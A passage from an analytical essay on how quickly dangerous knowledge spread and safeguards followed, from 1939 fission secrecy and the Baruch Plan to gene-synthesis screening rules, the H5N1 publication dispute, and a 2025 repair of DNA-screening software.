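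Joliot refused on 7 April. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His team could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees, and if others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought that a bomb was many years away and that copies of the papers would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American press release had wrongly stated that a group in Washington had already announced the team's result, so the secret seemed to be out. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the scheme more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

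On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Weart describes this early work as research into nuclear energy and says only that Joliot's paper may have influenced the Soviet Union. MIRI's summary makes the stronger claim that the paper caused several powers to start weapons programmes. Weart's narrower claim is safer because he can name the people who wrote to the British and German authorities.

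The scheme collapsed nine weeks after Szilard's first letter to Paris and one week after the actual proposal. Conditions were unusually favourable because only a few laboratories could do the experiments, many of the physicists were friends, and most of them feared Hitler. But the scheme needed everyone's consent, so one refusal was enough to end it.

Physicists tried again to restrict publication in 1940, with much more success. Scientists in France, Germany and Britain had stopped publishing on fission soon after war broke out in September 1939, but Americans had not. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors. He then asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had decided in 1939 that secrecy was hopeless, changed his mind and asked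 Fermi to comply. The government was little help, and when Szilard raised secrecy with the official uranium committee, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb, but he agreed to delay publication. On 15 June, however, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process, because they saw no connection with fission. A secrecy agreement can fail this way even if nobody breaks it, since people can't withhold a result whose importance they don't recognise.

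The Berkeley paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, where he had argued for censorship and become chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. He asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Authors would keep their claim to priority, because he planned to publish the papers later with their original dates. Within a few weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission without government involvement, more than a year before the United States entered the war.

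The scheme resembled the one that had failed in 1939, but the fall of France had changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. Breit could also work through an established scientific body, whereas Szilard had written to Paris as a private individual. And Breit did not need anyone abroad to agree.

It is hard to tell how much the silence achieved. Weart thinks publishing the carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and switched to a material they could never get enough of. Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have made little difference, since the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The secrecy also hurt the Allies, because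 British researchers followed the French in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

The silence may also have alerted the Soviet Union. By the usual account, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched Western journals early in 1942, noticed that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British research.

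### The Soviet bomb

Even between friendly governments, the knowledge took time to lead to action. In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, worked out that enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 could be separated for a bomb. According to Byers's *Fermi and Szilard*, the joint project to build one began only late in 1941, after the physicist Mark Oliphant had alerted American colleagues to their memorandum.

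Stalin launched a crash programme in August 1945, the month of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. His designers had Fuchs's description of the American bomb, but Bostrom, citing the historian David Holloway, writes that without espionage the Soviet Union would have succeeded "within another year or two". If so, espionage accounts for only a modest part of the speed, and perfect security would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six.

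Some American officials had expected the bomb to spread about this quickly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and high-grade uranium needed for a bomb. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and the Soviet test surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

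The American government had also helped the Soviet project by publishing the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945. Groves supported publication to justify the Manhattan Project's expense and to mark the limits of what people could discuss in public. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves cut a passage about an unexpected problem in the reactors from the second edition, and Soviet readers noticed when they compared the two editions. The deletion may have helped them by showing that the passage mattered.

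But much of the work could not be copied from a document. In 1946 the Soviet programme was still struggling to build an experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. One historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe estimates that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Bohr was among the first to ask for international control. In 1944, before any bomb had been built, he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiations. He left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but Roosevelt had concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

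After Hiroshima, proposals came quickly. The Soviet Union agreed in December 1945 to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly set it up the next month. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson completed a detailed plan. A panel led by David Lilienthal had drafted it, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical expert.

The Acheson-Lilienthal panel did not think inspectors could stop a determined state from cheating. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with a military use. States could still operate civilian reactors, using "denatured" fuel that the panel wrongly believed nobody could turn into a weapon. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would gain a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United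 States would hand over its bombs at the end of the process, but the plan did not say when the United States would have to stop making new ones.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American case. Baruch kept most of the plan but gave more of the mining and refining to private industry, added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and insisted that no state should be able to veto that punishment. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium resources as a first step. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's presentation. He proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones within three months of a treaty taking effect, with international controls to follow.

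The order of these steps was the hardest problem. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open itself to inspection while the Americans still had their bombs. Gromyko's required the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone had checked that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that Moscow had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, American leaders would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls because they saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe while their own army was demobilising.

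Both sides spent much of the debate on the veto, which probably mattered less. Acheson and other critics of Baruch observed that if a state broke the treaty, cooperation at the United Nations would break down with or without a veto. The other parties could still go to war. The Soviet Union, however, did not see the United Nations as a neutral judge, because most members sided with Washington, and the veto was its only protection there.

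The more basic obstacle to inspection was that any system thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where the Soviet plants were, and the Americans had the bombers to attack those plants. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for inspection bodies in November 1946, after a scientific adviser complained that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification. According to the Wilson Center's commentary, this should not be read as a wish for agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

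On 31 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Historians disagree about whether any plan could have passed. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes, each probably sufficient. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policy would have been enough, and the alternative conditions they consider are unlikely, such as equal military power on both sides or a Soviet Union content with junior status. One historian they cite speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

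The role of individuals is also disputed. Zaidi and Dafoe think Roosevelt would probably have handled the matter differently from Truman, but Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his. Some historians treat Baruch's changes as protection against Soviet cheating, whereas Shane Maddock considers the plan an obvious propaganda ploy. It is also unclear when the chance for agreement ended. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes negotiations continuing until the Soviet test of 1949 ended that chance, while the Department of Energy calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side, so a confident verdict either way would be premature.

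Bostrom's second premise, about holdouts, fits this failure better than his first, that every stage of an agreement takes time. A detailed official plan was ready ten months after Hiroshima, so delay explains little of the failure. The plan failed because the two countries that had to agree had conflicting interests. A few more years of talks would probably not have helped while one side had the bomb and the other was building it. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that parity would have made a bargain easier to find, and the two powers did begin to limit their arsenals by treaty after both had large ones.

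The United States could also have tried to impose a solution by force. Several generals favoured a preventive war while it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and Bertrand Russell called on it to threaten one. Zaidi and Dafoe offer several explanations for why the government held back: the public was tired of war, officials overestimated the American lead, and an attack would probably have led the Soviet army to overrun much of Europe.

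### What three physicists could do with a library

In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to learn whether a country with limited resources could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. It assigned the design to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use only published literature and unclassified computing and technical support, according to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025). The committee overseeing the experiment communicated with them only in writing, because even a facial expression might have revealed that they were on the right track.

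Livermore planned for the work to take one year, but it took about three, ending in the spring of 1967 with a hypothetical test. The laboratory concluded that a government with modest resources could develop a "credible" weapon. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at Livermore, later told Dobson and Selden that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

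Nobody built the device, so the claim that it would have worked remains an expert opinion. The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubt it, but censors have removed so much of an internal critique that outsiders can't judge its objections. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. But they also had an advantage over the Los Alamos scientists, because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of later publications on the relevant physics.

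The experiment weakens the case that tacit knowledge keeps people from designing a bomb, but it did not test the skills needed to build one. Three people had designed the weapon, but the report estimated that producing the plutonium would require plants costing about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run them with a staff of several hundred.

### The treaty or the material?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, far fewer than one would expect if knowledge had been the main obstacle.

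The eventual controls were much weaker than the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. States created the IAEA in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and to check that its materials were not used in weapons, but they kept ownership of their own plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, while the five that had tested before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

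The IAEA was founded eight years after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, too late to prevent a second nuclear power. But it remained possible for decades to prevent dozens of states from getting the bomb, and only five had tested one when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed.

That second window existed mostly because a government needed years of industrial effort to make the fuel, even though the physics was largely public by 1940. The scarcity of fuel is also the best explanation for why no terrorist group is known to have had a nuclear weapon, since such groups sign no treaties and some would gladly have used one. Inspection depends on this scarcity too. Inspectors can watch reactors and enrichment plants because these are large and fairly few. If a bomb could be made from glass and metal, as in Bostrom's thought experiment, inspectors would have nothing useful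 to watch.

But Germany and Japan have had the industry to make the material for decades and still do not have the bomb, so scarcity cannot be what stopped them. Five states tested a bomb in the 26 years after the discovery of fission. Only three more have done so openly in the 56 years since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, even though the technology has become more familiar. This suggests that the treaty helped, but American security guarantees may have helped as much, and the states least interested in a bomb were probably the most willing to sign. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal. The treaty probably restrained some undecided industrial states, though the record does not show how many.

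### Arms control after New START

Limits on the arsenals of the existing powers have proved less durable. The number of nuclear weapons in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and the first treaties to limit the American and Soviet arsenals came later. The last of these treaties, New START, took effect in 2011 and capped the deployed long-range weapons of the United States and Russia at 1,550 each. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

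The treaty had been failing for some time. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but continued to honour the limits, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, however, cites an American report that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally accepted, and on the day the treaty expired he called for a new and "modernized" one.

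The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported no active negotiations at that point. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* was a little more hopeful, citing reports that the two countries had agreed to keep talking about a successor. The American position makes a successor treaty harder to reach. RFE/RL reported that Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference on 6 February that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate. A wider agreement would presumably also need the consent of China, which has its own reasons to refuse.

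The United States and Russia could each expand their nuclear forces faster than diplomats are likely to agree on new limits. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned the Senate that Russia could "sprint ahead" by loading more warheads onto its missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. In March 2025, while the treaty was still in force, the physicist Glaser (2025) noted in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* that the number of nuclear weapons in the world was increasing for the first time since the end of the Cold War.

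## How fast did gene synthesis spread, and when did screening arrive?

Gene synthesis, the business of making DNA to order from a written sequence, is the nearest thing biology has to a bottleneck, as there is no scarce material like enriched uranium for inspectors to watch. Customers submit a sequence online and receive the DNA by post. Before filling an order, a supplier that screens compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checks who the customer is. Suppliers and officials have discussed screening since the early 2000s, but it was not until November 2026 that the United States issued a lasting rule requiring anyone to buy from a firm that screens.

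### The pause of 1974

Biologists had reacted much faster a generation earlier. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from different organisms, and the next year Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues got bacteria to copy foreign genes. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks of recombinant DNA. Berg led the committee it set up, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as those that might give bacteria genes from tumour viruses.

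In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions proportional to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should still wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued guidelines in June 1976. No laboratory is known to have broken the moratorium.

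Berg had several advantages over Szilard, whose 1939 scheme also relied on a small circle of scientists. The people who signed Berg's letter included those best placed to do the experiments, so they were mainly restraining themselves. They asked for a short delay in some experiments and left everyone free to publish. The most likely victims of an accident were the researchers and their neighbours, and no war was coming in which the results might be decisive. After the conference, the NIH could withhold grants from anyone who ignored its guidelines.

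Critics have long complained that the organisers limited the agenda to accidental hazards and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. Leaving out weapons looks serious in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to them. The public was largely absent, and Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists were making public policy in private. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, so private companies followed them by choice.

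The NIH relaxed its guidelines over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. Asilomar is good evidence that a research community can stop quickly, but it doesn't show that stopping averted a disaster. It also involved people who wanted to avoid doing harm, whereas screening is meant to catch customers who may want to cause it.

### From polio to horsepox

In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, New York, announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, specialists were not surprised. David Baltimore and Vincent Racaniello had sequenced the virus in 1981 and shown soon afterwards that a DNA copy of it was infectious, though they had started from real virus, which the Stony Brook team did not use.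 Eckard Wimmer, a member of the team, told the *New York Times* that the work was meant as a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing".

This makes it hard to say when the danger became recognisable. An expert might have foreseen it in 1981, though few laboratories could have bought the DNA then. Policymakers took notice in 2002.

In October 2005 American researchers reported that they had rebuilt the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the American government had set up the year before, reviewed the work before publication and supported releasing it. Supporters of publication thought the results would help in preparing for the next pandemic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in the *New York Times* that publishing the genome was extremely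 foolish, and compared it to publishing the design of a nuclear weapon.

The third milestone came in January 2018, when the Canadian virologist David Evans and his colleagues reported making horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not regulated, but it is related to smallpox, and experts had considered viruses with such large genomes too difficult to make. News reports put the cost at about $100,000. Critics questioned publishing a method that might also be used to make smallpox. The journal, *PLOS ONE*, had a committee review the paper and decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Epstein and colleagues write that the result led the government and the industry to consider how to strengthen screening.

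The price of gene-length DNA fell from roughly ten dollars a base or more around 2000 to about one dollar by 2007 and about ten cents by the late 2010s. This brought synthesis within the budget of ordinary laboratories, but it also made screening harder to pay for. Comparing sequences by computer costs almost nothing, but an expert has to review any match and perhaps call the customer. As DNA prices fell, the same hour of expert time took a larger share of the revenue from each order. Suppliers were already complaining about this in 2009, and did so again when the government asked for comments in 2020.

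Benchtop synthesisers let laboratories make their own DNA instead of ordering it from a supplier. Simple models for short strands date from the 1980s, and more capable ones came on the market in the past decade or so. The Harvard geneticist George Church proposed licensing such machines as early as 2004, and in 2007 a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute and its partners listed their owners as a point for intervention.

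### Screening by choice

A few firms began screening before any government asked them to. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, agreed to test a program that compared orders with the genomes of pathogens controlled under American law. In June 2004, Church went much further and proposed that suppliers screen every order and that a clearing house investigate suspicious ones. Recognition, the first part of the response time, therefore took at most two years from the poliovirus paper.

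The industry had its own reasons to organise. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in the vaccine, and suppliers feared that filling an innocent order could be a serious felony. In June 2006 *The Guardian* reported that one of its journalists had used an invented company name to buy a fragment of smallpox DNA and have it delivered to a house in London. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer to prevent misuse and to head off regulation they considered badly designed. They agreed with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, but the consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

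A lasting screening arrangement came out of what *Nature* called a "standards war". In July 2009 a mainly German trade group, the International Association Synthetic Biology, said it would publish a code of conduct that November. Under the code, human experts would assess the closest match to each order. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper check by computer alone. Critics objected that it was weaker than what many firms already did, and the two companies dropped the idea by September. The trade group finished its code on 3 November. On 19 November GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with a protocol very similar to the trade group's code. Members had to screen customers as well as sequences and keep records for eight years.

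It took seven years from the poliovirus paper for two rival standards to emerge, and then only about four months for the firms to settle on nearly the same one.

The government moved more slowly. In December 2006 the NSABB recommended common, mandatory screening standards and advised the government to make federal research money conditional on using suppliers that complied. An interagency group that started work in June 2007 preferred voluntary guidance, because officials could update it more easily than a law and would not need to create a regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services published this guidance in October 2010.

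Despite the promised flexibility, the first revision came 13 years later. The White House started a review in 2018, but it lapsed, and the department started again in August 2020. It published a draft in April 2022 and the final text in October 2023. The new guidance covered RNA and shorter sequences, and it addressed research institutions and makers of benchtop machines as well as suppliers.

Part of the delay had a scientific cause. In 2010 the National Academies found that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease. Officials could ask firms to look for pathogens already on a legal list, but they could not give a general definition of a dangerous sequence. Even in 2023 the government acknowledged that a full database of such sequences might not exist yet.

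A 2015 report from the Venter Institute found that most suppliers followed the voluntary screening guidance, and it repeated the NSABB's advice about federal money. Suppliers that screen have since become some of the strongest advocates of making screening a legal requirement. Gammack, who works at one such company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, so a firm that skips it may win the customer.

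### From guidance to a rule

President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence of October 2023 required federal agencies to make screening a condition of research grants. The resulting framework was published in 2024. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, its first stage was due to take effect on 26 April 2025 and a stricter second stage on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would vouch for their own compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Department of Homeland Security were supposed to develop ways of checking them, but had not done so when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

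On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He also asked for a plan to extend screening beyond federally funded research. Neither had appeared by June 2026, when Epstein and colleagues reported that American researchers were unsure which rules applied to them. The order was meant to strengthen enforcement, but in the meantime the country had no screening requirement in force.

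The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence) with software that NIST has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years.

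The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the step from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would get the money for so much work in so short a time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s coverage. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, since it only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. She would also like more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in an outbreak of any origin.

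The larger gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, a gap that Asilomar's guidelines also had. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. This figure may understate the gap's importance, since someone planning an attack has no particular reason to apply for a grant. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover suppliers more widely. The Senate bill, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Neither bill had become law by mid-November. A future president could also withdraw the November policy, as Trump withdrew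 the last one.

| Place | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Rule issued for recipients of federal life-science funding, in full force from October 2027; bills for the rest of the market pending |
| California | A 2022 law requires the state university system to set guidance on buying from suppliers with safeguards |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 |
| European Union | Binding law proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
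| New Zealand | Bill with a screening mandate stalled |
| China | No national screening rule; some large suppliers belong to the IGSC |

The European proposal is the broadest of these. It would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the European Union, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). British ministers have also been considering legislation, though The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported only that amending existing laws was one option. In the United States, older laws still control who may possess certain pathogens and some of their genomes, so a supplier that ships a controlled sequence to the wrong customer can be liable even where it isn't required to screen.

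It is hard to establish how much of the market screens. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, of which only 69 have screening that outsiders can identify from public information. That is about one in ten companies, though some of the others may screen without saying so. The IGSC has long claimed that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity for gene synthesis. Both figures could be right if most of the suppliers that don't screen are small. Neither figure measures the share of orders screened, and the IGSC's comes from the industry itself.

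*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), an article from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a target of more than 80 per cent of companies screening both orders and customers by 2030. Based on the public count, the share would have to rise about eightfold in little more than three years. Even a high share would be less reassuring than it sounds, because someone with bad intentions needs only one willing supplier.

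American buyers make perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins think a rule for the whole American market could plausibly reach about half of all orders, since foreign firms would have to comply to sell there. The November policy covers fewer orders because it leaves out private buyers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says China has about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers, and proposes putting screening on the agenda of talks between the two governments.

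Screening also does not guarantee a good decision. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders that the researchers thought should have raised concern. The IGSC called the study misleading, because the suppliers knew the orders came from people connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The new American policy would have NIST run such tests regularly, which may settle some of these arguments.

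### The dispute over H5N1

Screening restricts access to a material, but for much of biology, governments have only been able to try to restrict information. The best-known attempt concerned the bird flu virus H5N1, which has killed about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta that September.

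In December the NSABB asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions but withhold the details that would let others repeat the work, the first time it had made such a request. About a month later, on 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of experiment. They could organise so quickly for much the same reason as Berg's committee: few laboratories did the work, and their leaders signed.

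The attempt to withhold the details did not last. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the NSABB reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June. The pause continued until January 2013, far beyond the planned 60 days.

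Practical problems were much of the reason for the reversal. Health officials in countries with bird flu wanted the details for surveillance, but nobody had a system for sharing them with legitimate users while keeping them from everyone else, and the participants at the Geneva meeting saw no way to create one quickly. A trusted body already in place, with rules for access, could have helped.

Bostrom is probably right that the dispute made the results more famous, since newspapers around the world covered the argument for months. But Fouchier had already announced his result before the NSABB stepped in, and an airborne version of such a deadly virus would have been news anyway. By December 2011 the idea that such a virus was possible was public, so the NSABB could protect only the specific data. Its intervention delayed publication of those data by about six months and helped spread the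 idea. That was a bad trade if anyone dangerous learned something useful from the publicity, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

Governments took much longer to decide which experiments to allow. The United States suspended funding for some work of this kind from 2014 to 2017. In July 2026, almost 15 years after Fouchier's talk in Malta, it replaced its earlier federal rules with a new policy, described in Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which roughly means work that could make a pathogen more harmful or harder to stop, with serious consequences for society.

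### The repair of 2025

A more recent case went better. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had found a weakness in screening software, connected with AI tools for designing proteins, and had organised a repair before making the weakness public. The group included people from the suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies and from builders of screening tools. By Microsoft's account, the confidential work took about ten months. The researchers first told American officials and the makers of the affected software, as computer security researchers warn a vendor before publishing a flaw.

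Epstein and colleagues report that the repaired software missed 3 per cent of the malicious sequences in a second test. The test was done on a computer with a chosen set of sequences, so the 3 per cent is not an estimate of how many real orders would get through. The repair also has no effect at suppliers that haven't updated their software or don't screen at all.

The researchers left the sensitive data out of the paper and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva body that began work in 2024. It decides who may see the data. Applicants must show who they are and why they need the material, and the conditions are tightest for the most sensitive parts. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of full publication. The arrangement is close to what the participants in the H5N1 dispute had wanted but could not set up.

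The speed also depended on the IGSC having existed since 2009, the screening tools already being in use, and the people who could fix them being easy to find. If the same weakness had been found in 2002, there would have been almost no software to fix.

### How long the safeguards took

The lag depends a good deal on what counts as a safeguard, so the table dates both the first broad voluntary measure that addressed each milestone and the first American rule that bound researchers through their funding.

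| Milestone | Voluntary measure | Lag | Binding rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1972 | Moratorium, July 1974 | About 2 years | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | About 4 years |
| Poliovirus, 2002 | Industry protocols, November 2009 | 7 years | November 2026 policy, in full force October 2027 | 25 years |
| 1918 influenza virus, October 2005 | The same | 4 years | The same | 22 years |
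| Horsepox, January 2018 | Revised US guidance, October 2023 | Almost 6 years | The same | Almost 10 years |

The delay in the horsepox row is somewhat too long, because IGSC members were already screening for smallpox in 2018. But the binding dates may be too early, because NIST still has to verify the software and the policy could change before October 2027.

In each case, people recognized the danger quickly and spent most of the time reaching agreement. The NSABB recommended tying federal money to screening in December 2006, and the government has since issued a policy that will do so, almost exactly 20 years after the recommendation. Foreign holdouts caused little of this delay, since one government could have acted alone. Much of the industry and both main parties also supported the measure. Bostrom's first premise, that agreement takes time at every stage, therefore fits gene synthesis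 better than it fits the Baruch Plan.

Some experts would not call this a failure. Epstein and colleagues describe two schools of thought. One regards screening requirements as largely for show, because institutions already supervise the people who do this research. If that is right, there was little reason to hurry. The other school fears an engineered pandemic and wants universal screening.

Nobody is known to have caused a mass-casualty outbreak with synthetic DNA, but the record is so short that this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of such an outbreak had been 2 per cent in every year since 2002, the probability of seeing none in 24 years would be about 62 per cent. Even at 12 per cent a year, it would be about 5 per cent. The early years are also weaker evidence than the recent ones, because synthetic DNA was more expensive then and fewer people could use it.

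The record is evidence against the most alarming possibility, that making a known virus from its sequence was as easy as Bostrom's easy nukes. If it had been, 24 years without a disaster would be very hard to explain, particularly as many suppliers had no visible screening for most of that time. But the reason may be that biological work demands skill, or that few people want to make such a virus, and neither of those is due to the safeguards. Screening may have deterred some people, but they would have left no trace.

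The reaction window for synthetic viruses has so far been long enough for a slow response, though nobody could have known in 2002 that it would be. Governments and firms did little in those years to lengthen it. If AI tools or better machines reduce the need for skill, the remaining gaps in screening will matter more because more people will be able to exploit them.

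## How fast are published software flaws exploited, and can defenders organise in time?

If any present technology spreads at the speed Bostrom fears, it is probably the software exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Someone who obtains a working exploit needs only a computer and a target, whereas someone who orders the DNA of a virus still has to do difficult laboratory work. Defenders have advantages that the physicists of 1939 lacked, including settled procedures for reporting flaws and almost universal agreement that a known flaw needs fixing. They spend most of their time getting the fix onto every machine.

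### What a fix gives away

A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. An n-day is a flaw that the maker has already fixed but that attackers can still exploit on any machine without the update.

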